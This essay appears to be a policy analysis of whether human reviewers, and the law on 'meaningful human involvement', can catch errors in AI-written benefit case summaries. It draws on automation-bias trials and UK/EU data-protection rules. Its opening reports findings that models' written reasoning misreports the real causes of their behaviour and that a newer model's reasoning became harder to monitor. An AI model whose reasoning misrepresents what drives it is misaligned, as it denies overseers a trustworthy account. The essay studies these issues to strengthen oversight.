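According to Ferrara's summary of earlier studies, a model's written reasoning systematically misreports the causes of its behaviour. He also cites an opposite case, in which the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 contained politically sensitive material that its final answers left out. Lu and colleagues, cited in Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey, found that reasoning and final answer often diverged when models were poor judges of their own knowledge. Passages in which a model appeared to reconsider often had little effect on its confidence. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't tell how long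 its own reasoning was.

Other results are more encouraging. In the same survey, Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5, unlike the older GPT-4o, could describe how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can. In a 2025 experiment, which Lindsey and Singh et al. both describe, Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately without seeing the choices they had made. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from general knowledge.

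Plunkett and colleagues accept that their models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing each decision as they made it. This matters for casework because a model's statement that it gives most weight to medical evidence could be true in general even if the model missed the medical evidence in a particular file.

Newer models aren't necessarily easier for reviewers to monitor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can spot problems in what the model is doing. When it decreases, a reviewer who finds no problems has less reason to believe there are none, though the decrease doesn't make any particular piece of reasoning false.

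An office can test a model's stated reason without taking it on trust. If the stated reason for leaving out a doctor's letter is that a later report repeated it, staff can remove the report and rerun the summary several times, since the output varies. If the letter is still missing, duplication probably wasn't the cause. If it appears, the result supports the explanation, because a plausible but false one could have failed the test.

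### Whether a machine could ever understand its limits

Some people make the stronger claim that a machine cannot understand its own limits even in principle. One argument is that understanding requires conscious experience, so if a language model has none, it does not understand "I may be wrong about this date" even when it writes those words.

The experiments can't settle whether models are conscious. Lindsey points out that representing one's own mental states is necessary for consciousness under some theories but may be irrelevant under theories centered on biology. He advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results.

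But an official doesn't need to settle whether a model is conscious. A model with no experience would still be extremely useful if it marked every faulty summary and no others. Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable without understanding anything. Consciousness may matter to whether anyone can blame a model or owe it anything, but it doesn't directly affect whether a savings figure is right.

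How a warning arises still has some practical importance, because a threshold that works on typed files might fail on scanned ones, while a mechanism that actually monitors the model's reading might work on both. This is a reason to test warnings on unfamiliar files, whichever philosophical account of them is correct.

People can't fully observe their own workings either. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with an influential 1977 account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour afterwards. A caseworker's account of why she missed a letter may be no more accurate than a model's. Her manager can still rely on her work if its quality is known and somebody can check it against the file.

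A different argument, from logic, shows that no program can correctly predict the yes-or-no answer of every program. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own code and then gives the opposite answer. The prediction would then be wrong. In 1936 Alan Turing used similar reasoning to show that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

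The proof is sound, but it rules out only a predictor that is right in every case, including cases designed to defeat it. It doesn't imply that a model must misjudge any particular share of benefit summaries. People face a similar limit, since anyone who hears a prediction of her next word can say a different one. The proof also concerns predicting what a program will do, but an office can find out what its model will write by running it. The office's difficulty is knowing whether the text is true, which depends on the claimant's file.

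Only measured behaviour bears directly on whether an official may rely on an output. Some models sometimes report correctly on their internal states, and some decline questions they would probably get wrong, which counts against the claim that models can never observe or explain their own workings. But this evidence gives an official little reason to accept a model's explanation without checking it. Even perfect introspection would not prevent every error. A model could truthfully report that it had read £16,500 on page 12 when a clean copy of the page shows £6,500.

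## How well human reviewers catch errors in generated text

Many of a model's errors can't be detected from its confidence or explanations, so people have to find them by reading the output. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, 84% of organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight. These figures are self-reported and don't show what share of the errors the checks find. An office can't easily learn this from its records either, because they don't identify the errors its reviewers missed. Researchers instead give people outputs with known errors and count how many people notice them.

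### Review as a detection task

A reviewer can stop a faulty summary (a hit) or pass it (a miss). She can also pass a correct summary, or object to it when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). The usual calculation counts only the first pair:

residual errors = errors produced × (1 − share detected)

At 60% detection, 200 of the invented benefits office's 500 monthly errors remain. That would be the whole story if false alarms did no harm. Many don't, because the reviewer looks at the file, finds that the summary was right and has lost only a few minutes. But sometimes she will "correct" a figure that was right. If she does this to a share *f* of the 9,500 correct summaries, and catches a share *c* of the errors, then

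errors after review = 500 × (1 − *c*) + 9,500 × *f*

With *c* at 60% and *f* at 1%, the office ends up with 295 errors, compared with 200 if *f* were zero. If *f* rises above about 3.2%, the office has more errors than it started with. The limit is so low because correct summaries outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1.

The same imbalance affects how suspicious a reviewer ought to be before she objects. Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study things like radar operators looking for faint blips, separates two influences on her performance. One is how different faulty and correct summaries look to her, measured by d′, the same quantity that Park and colleagues used for models. The other is her cut-off, meaning how suspicious a summary has to look before she stops it. The cut-off that minimises the total cost of her mistakes depends on a ratio, K:

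K = (share of summaries that are correct × cost of a false alarm) / (share that are faulty × cost of a miss)

A reviewer should object only when the signs she sees are at least K times as likely in a faulty summary as in a correct one. In the benefits office, K is 19 if both mistakes are equally bad. The table shows how a fairly perceptive reviewer, with a d′ of 2, performs at different cut-offs.

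| How she sets her cut-off | Errors caught, of 500 | Correct summaries stopped, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| As if half of all summaries were faulty (K = 1) | about 420 | about 1,500 |
| As if a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm (K = 1.9) | about 380 | about 890 |
| As if both mistakes cost the same (K = 19) | about 160 | about 64 |

The reviewer's eyesight and knowledge of benefits are the same in every row. She catches 84% of the errors in the first row and 32% in the last only because she has adjusted to how rare errors are and how little a miss seems to matter. A reviewer whose manager complains about every needless query, and who rarely hears about the errors she passed, has good reason to move towards the bottom row, and it would be unfair to call her lazy.

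Fatigue and haste can do a different kind of damage by reducing what she takes in. If her d′ fell from 2 to 1 and she followed the rule in the last row, she would stop only about four of the 500 faulty summaries. These figures are idealised, but they show why a modest loss of attention can matter so much when errors are rare. A trial registration on MedPath lists time pressure, fatigue during long shifts and reduced vigilance among the conditions that can make doctors accept bad AI advice. The list is based on general knowledge of medical work, and the trial didn't vary these conditions.

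Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI becomes more accurate, so a person working with a better system can do worse overall than one working with a weaker system. Suppose the benefits office buys a model that makes 400 errors a month instead of 500, and its reviewers become less careful and catch 45% of errors instead of 60%. They would then miss 220 errors a month, 20 more than before.

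### Doctors who received wrong advice

The best experiments with language models come from medicine, where researchers can write a case with a known answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the AI, and everyone could also use ordinary medical references. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

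Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if those doctors did as well as the others on the cases with unaltered advice, they got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the rest.

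The doctors showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even though they had been warned about it and were free to ignore the AI. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It doesn't measure the value of the training either, because both groups received it. Errors in half of the cases are also far more than a working office would tolerate. If errors become harder to detect as they become rarer, reviewers in practice could do worse than these doctors.

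Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered each question alone, then saw the answer chosen by CORA, a retrieval system built on the open model Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own.

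The doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and only one got worse. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This is encouraging evidence that the system helped them, although some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

A government office usually wants to know whether a human reviewer improves the machine's output. The published counts are detailed enough to work that out.

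| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA's answer right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA's answer wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

Treated as reviewers, the doctors corrected about a third of CORA's 92 wrong answers. But they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 (about 10%) of the 644 cases that CORA had got right. This left 128 wrong answers, compared with 92 if they had accepted every answer CORA proposed.

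In 48 of the 92 cases where CORA's answer was wrong, the doctor had been right before she saw it, and in 31 of these she kept her answer. In the other 44 she had also been wrong, and none of those cases ended with a right answer. This is to be expected, because the participants had been told not to use textbooks or ask colleagues. A caseworker who has the claimant's file should be able to correct an error even if she didn't know the right figure beforehand. The rates in the table therefore don't show how well she would do, but they suggest that a reviewer adds little when she can check the output only against her own memory.

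### Longer explanations and citations

Reviewers usually get an answer with paragraphs of reasons and, increasingly, links. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how such text affects people's judgement of whether an answer is right. They showed 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, to each of 301 people in the United States, most with no expertise in the subjects. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

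In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They were long, short or left out, leaving only the answer and the expression of confidence. For the GPT-3.5 questions, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People trusted the unsure answers less. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, but the extra text didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured there being no real difference.

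Asking a model to justify its summary may not make the summary easier to check. The reasons give the reviewer more to read and more grounds for confidence, but they don't necessarily help her tell whether a savings figure in the summary is right. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, mentions research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

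Reviewers can follow citations to a source, and in Chanda and colleagues' study citations were informative on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters thought at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. However, when CORA was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

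Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that readers don't reliably notice the difference. A benefits reviewer could make the same mistake with a link to a genuine page about savings limits that doesn't cover the claimant's kind of account. However, the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors may have rated a citation as supportive partly because they had already changed their minds to agree with CORA's answer. An experiment that varied the citations separately from the answers could settle this.

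### What older tools can teach

Most research on automation bias concerns systems that produce a score, a category or a recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

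Experiments on public officials and similar professionals have produced more mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked participants to assess teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance, which other evidence contradicted. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In two studies, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so neither study found automation bias in that sense. The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. The researchers call this selective adherence.

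*‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. An officer may well reject a bad recommendation that strikes her as odd, but she is unlikely to catch one that agrees with what she already believes.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, because the participants'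 own preferences still influenced their decisions. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the abstract published by the European Commission.

In describing this result, the European Commission (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The European Commission (2025) later emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, and concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. The two accounts are compatible. If each decision was a choice between two options, two people choosing independently at random would agree half the time, and the observed 55% is not much higher. The overseers readily objected, but their objections were unrelated to whether the advice was biased. A reviewer who rejects 45% of faulty outputs and 45% of correct ones may look independent-minded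 to her manager, but her d′, the measure in detection theory of how well she tells the two apart, is zero.

The tendency to accept what one already believes probably carries over to generated text, since it depends more on the reader than on the tool. A summary that says a claimant "failed to disclose" her savings may get less scrutiny from an official who already suspects people like her. The particular numbers in these results seem less safe to carry over. A mammogram rating is one judgement, and the radiologist has the image in front of her. A case summary may contain forty statements, and the official may be reading it instead of the file she would need to check them against. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the worry that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. The trial in Pakistan shows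 that the bias occurs with language models, but not that it is stronger than with a score.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and used this kind of evidence to argue against them. As Crick summarises it, Green argues that the policies often give people oversight tasks that, on the evidence, they cannot reliably perform, and that the requirement may offer false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. The false reassurance is a more serious problem than money wasted on ineffective review. If the promise of a reviewer persuades a minister to approve a system she would otherwise have refused, the rule has caused the errors that the reviewer then misses.

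Whether that has happened in a given office depends on what the system replaced. Suppose that caseworkers in the benefits office used to write the summaries by hand and made 150 material errors a month. The model makes 500, reviewers catch 300, and the 200 that remain are 50 more than before. The review looks productive because it catches real errors, but it has helped bring in a worse process. If the caseworkers used to make 300 errors a month, the same review has helped bring in a better one. Few offices have counted these errors, which is part of Green's point. The US health research agency AHRQ makes a similar criticism in a brief on AI in diagnosis, observing that people are not always the effective and consistent reviewers that the human-in-the-loop model needs.

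Evidence from medical record-keeping suggests that people can be good at catching errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up clinical conversations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the two percentages are comparable, reviewers cut the error rate by about 88%. With the same reduction, the benefits office would have about 60 errors left instead of 200.

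However, the conditions were favourable because errors were so common that a reader would expect to find one, which is close to the first row of the earlier table. A misheard word also often produces a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to read well. According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. It also reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. An office that wants to achieve the 88% figure would presumably have to pay for that editing time.

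Expertise helps up to a point, which partly supports the objection that Green's evidence describes the wrong reviewers and that expertise and training would help. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI outputs more often, and that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. The second finding may matter more to government, since the outputs hardest to check, such as a summary of a ninety-page file, are also the ones that save the most time.

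The evidence on training is thinner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from a language model when they have had AI training or use it in a collaborative workflow. But the doctors in Pakistan were still clearly vulnerable after 20 hours of training. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. So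 trained doctors still had room to improve, and warnings about specific cases helped them where general knowledge about AI had not been enough.

### When two are better than one

Medical trials usually don't support the assumption, often made by defenders of review, that a person and a model together must outperform either alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. According to *AI Consilium*, a later trial on managing patients' care found that using GPT-4 improved doctors' scores but took them longer, and that doctors with the model did not necessarily outperform the model alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett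 and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but again the pair did not necessarily outperform the model.

These results depend on tidy written cases that contain everything needed for the answer, which rules out the main thing a human reviewer could contribute: information the model never received. By the earlier formula, review reduces the number of errors only if 500 × *c* exceeds 9,500 × *f*, so the reviewer must find faulty summaries without spoiling many correct ones. A caseworker who remembers the claimant's phone call, or has the original bank statement open, can do that because she has evidence for her corrections. Somebody who has only the summary and a general feeling about it will be guessing, both when changing a summary and when leaving it alone.

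Steyvers and colleagues' experiment shows people guessing when they review a model's answers. Participants could answer multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, but the model had been right in 39% of the same cases, so their changes slightly reduced accuracy. In a simulation where the model's wording always matched its internal confidence, people got better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, but their own answers didn't improve. Reviewers who know that an answer is doubtful still need to find the right one, and in an office they can often find it in the file, if they have the file and check it.

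### Whether people know their own limits better

In the same experiment, the models' internal confidence was a better guide to whether their answers were correct than the participants' confidence in those answers. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and their estimates were further from the truth than the models' own. These results count against one argument for human review, that people, unlike models, know when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer.

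In the benefits office, if suspicion follows the usual bell curves, a reviewer with an AUC of about 0.6 who picked out the 2,000 most doubtful-looking summaries would find about 150 of the 500 errors. Choosing at random would find 100, and the model, with an AUC of 0.75, would find about 260. The comparison is slightly unfair to the people, who were mostly laypeople judging specialist answers and saw only the text, while the researchers could read the models' probabilities directly. But officials often also have only a fluent summary and no access to the model's probabilities. Those probabilities are probably a better guide to a summary's reliability than a judgment based only on how it reads.

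Experts have this problem too. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right in 171 cases. In 61 of these, more than a third, the doctor kept the wrong answer even though the right one was on the screen. Some models in Ackerman's Delegate Game were similarly reluctant to rely on a better teammate. In the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer 17 times. The doctors therefore trusted themselves too much in some cases and too little in others, and it would be hard to fix both by telling them to be more sceptical.

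In Cash and colleagues' research, people, unlike the models, adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done. A reviewer could presumably learn in the same way which kinds of summary she tends to misjudge, but only if someone tells her which of the ones she approved turned out to be wrong.

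## When the law treats human involvement as meaningful

None of the main legal tests of human involvement requires a reviewer to catch a set share of errors. The tests concern the conditions of the review, such as what information the reviewer had, how well trained they were and whether they could change the result. A review can therefore pass even when the reviewer misses two errors in three, and can fail when an observant reviewer lacks the power to reject a summary.

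A claimant at the invented benefits office has £6,500 in savings, but the model's summary of her file lists £16,500. The office refuses anyone with more than £16,000, the same limit as for Universal Credit. The caseworker reads the summary but not the file, and refuses the claim. The caseworker signs the refusal and could have withheld her signature, which suggests that a person decided. But the figure that settled the claim came from the model, and she could not have noticed the error without opening the file.

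### What depends on the answer

In the UK, a claimant's rights depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old rule on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. They came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The articles cover only significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a benefit is one example in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making.

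If the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful, Article 22C requires the office to give the claimant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B adds stricter conditions for "special category" data, which includes health data. Without the claimant's explicit consent, a wholly automated refusal of a disability benefit based on doctors' letters would normally need both a law that requires or authorises it and a substantial public interest.

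Article 22 of the EU's GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The UK used the same three grounds until the reform, as Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explains. The ICO describes the new British approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy. So if a caseworker's involvement doesn't count as meaningful, a British office can generally keep making the decisions as long as it provides the safeguards, while an office in the EU would need a law that authorises automated refusals.

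Under both systems, a claimant whom software alone has refused can insist that a person look at her case. She loses that right if a caseworker's glance at a summary counts as meaningful involvement, even though she may have gained very little from the glance. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, distinguishes two roles for human review: it helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the things the law requires for solely automated decisions. According to the report, many decisions outside Article 22 still carry duties of review and transparency under other rules. For example, the claimant could ask the office to correct the savings figure, because data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

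British law is less strict for law enforcement and the intelligence services. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, the rules for law enforcement cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force can also withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as it reasonably can. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. Under the intelligence services test, the caseworker's refusal would not count as entirely automated even if she had signed it without reading the summary, because she had the opportunity to influence it.

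### What the reviewer must have

Article 22A doesn't define "meaningful". It only tells people to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The detail is in the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under the draft, the human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
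- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

She should do this for every decision, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Building the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either.

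This guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and in late November the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version will inform a statutory code of practice on AI, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

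The table compares the draft with three other texts: the European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU AI Act's rules on the oversight of "high-risk" systems, and memorandum M-25-21, in which the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025 how to manage AI.

| What the reviewer needs | EU guidelines on Article 22 | ICO draft guidance | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | M-25-21 |
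|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Enough to interpret and act on the output |
| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Competence, training and support | Training and assessment for operators |
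| Independence | More than a token gesture | Real influence, more than a token gesture | Awareness of automation bias | Nothing specific |
| Time | No minimum | Before the decision takes effect, but no minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Power to disregard, override or reverse the output | Power to intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable |

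The caseworker probably has the authority that all four texts require, and a day's training might give her the competence. The texts differ on what information she needs. The European guidelines and the ICO's draft require her to consider the data behind the decision, while under the AI Act and M-25-21 she mostly needs to know about the system. She might know that the model misreads poor scans, and interpret its summary sensibly in general, without seeing the bank statement that shows £6,500.

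One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement helps the office less than it first seems to. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and a manager reviews the attendance records before issuing a warning. To do the same, the caseworker would have had to read the bank statement, but she saw only a model's account of the records.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, offers a closer comparison. The regulator engaged with more than 30 employers, most of whom thought their software only supported decisions. The evidence suggested that the software was often making them. In one case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. He looks closely at the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely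 automated, even though a person clicked the button and the green candidates in the same process got proper attention.

An office therefore can't pass the test once for a whole system. If caseworkers opened the file before awarding a benefit but relied on the summary when refusing one, the successful claimants would have had meaningful human involvement and those refused might not. Busy staff are likely to work this way, because when the summary shows savings above the limit, there seems to be nothing left to investigate.

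In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also examined reviewers' competence, in a case about Uber's removal of some drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their part was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. An employer that relies on human review may have to prove its reviewers' competence and involvement long afterwards, which is a practical reason to follow the ICO's advice about records. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a separate €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

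Independence gets the least attention in the four texts. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took it more seriously in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (HC 160, HL Paper 56). As Crick describes the report, the committee wanted a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output hasn't simply shaped. This standard is hard to meet for anyone who starts from a summary. The caseworker's only view of the claimant's savings is the one the model gave her, so she clearly fails the test. Even if a reviewer opens the file after reading the summary, the summary may affect what she looks for.

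The committee recommended that ministers use their powers under the UK GDPR to strengthen the safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare particular kinds of involvement to be meaningful or not. They could declare that someone who hasn't read the file is not meaningfully involved, or that reading a summary is enough. The government's reply was due by 14 November (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

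No one has specified how long a review must take. The draft guidance requires the review to happen while the result can still change, but a review three minutes before the deadline would satisfy that. Crick adds that a reviewer needs the practical power to act on her judgement in the time available. The duty to consider the relevant data still implies some minimum time, because no one can consider ninety pages in three minutes. An office that sets a three-minute target for a file of that length in effect ensures that its reviewers will not meet the information test.

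Only one definition depends on whether review improves decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its September 2025 discussion paper on human oversight defined meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment would not have met this definition, because they gave more wrong answers than the AI system alone, although they were qualified and free to disagree with it. This definition comes closest to what a claimant would care about, but it is hard to apply to a single refusal. The EDPS adopted it only for that paper, and it is not legally binding.

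### When the model's output is itself the decision

So far the question has been whether the caseworker did enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union has instead asked whether the software had already made the decision before a person became involved.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency explained the method only in general terms. It argued that it had made no decision, since the lender chose whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The EU judges were also concerned that if only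 the lender's step counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The benefits refusal is much like this. The caseworker took every fact from the summary, and a savings figure above £16,000 always leads to refusal. On that view, the model decided the claim when it wrote "£16,500", and the caseworker only carried out the decision when she signed it.

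The office would reply that a credit score evaluates a person, whereas the summary only repeated a number from her file, and got it wrong. If every statement that a decision depends on were itself a decision, a mistyped note of a phone call would be one too. The ICO's draft guidance partly supports each side. It defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. But it excludes the automatic application of a simple rule already set by a human, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. The savings limit looks like such a rule, but reading the bank statement does not.

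The wording of the summary therefore matters a great deal, even though the claimant loses the same money in each case. "The claimant has savings of £16,500" looks like assistance. "The claimant does not appear to be eligible" is a conclusion about her, and if caseworkers nearly always follow such conclusions, the reasoning in SCHUFA applies naturally. "The claimant's account of her savings is inconsistent" is somewhere between the two, since it evaluates her honesty without recommending anything.

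British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them because the judgment came after the UK had left the EU's legal order. Even without SCHUFA, the office could not rely merely on having a caseworker. In November 2026 the British regulator repeated that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

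### Rules that start from the system

The AI Act, M-25-21 and a Canadian directive all classify the system or its use before imposing oversight duties. A summarising tool can be classified in a way that exempts it from all of those duties.

Under the AI Act, systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. Their suppliers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Crick summarises it, Article 14 covers awareness of the system's limitations and of automation bias, and the ability to disregard, override or stop an output where appropriate. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are not yet in force. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August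 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports both new dates.

The Act also exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. The Act's introductory text mentions tools for handling files, including indexing, searching and processing text, and a supplier could plausibly put a summariser in that group. The claimant would reply that a summary materially influences the outcome when it is the only thing the caseworker reads. She would have a better argument if the tool profiled her, because the exemption is then unavailable.

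Whether the exemption applies may depend on how the office uses the system, since a summariser that is preparatory when caseworkers open every file could be decisive when they don't. Yet the Act classifies systems largely by the supplier's intended purpose. If an office uses a general chatbot to assess eligibility, the office can count as the supplier of a high-risk system under the Act, with heavier duties. An official who pastes a file into Copilot to save time is unlikely to know that the office could take on these duties.

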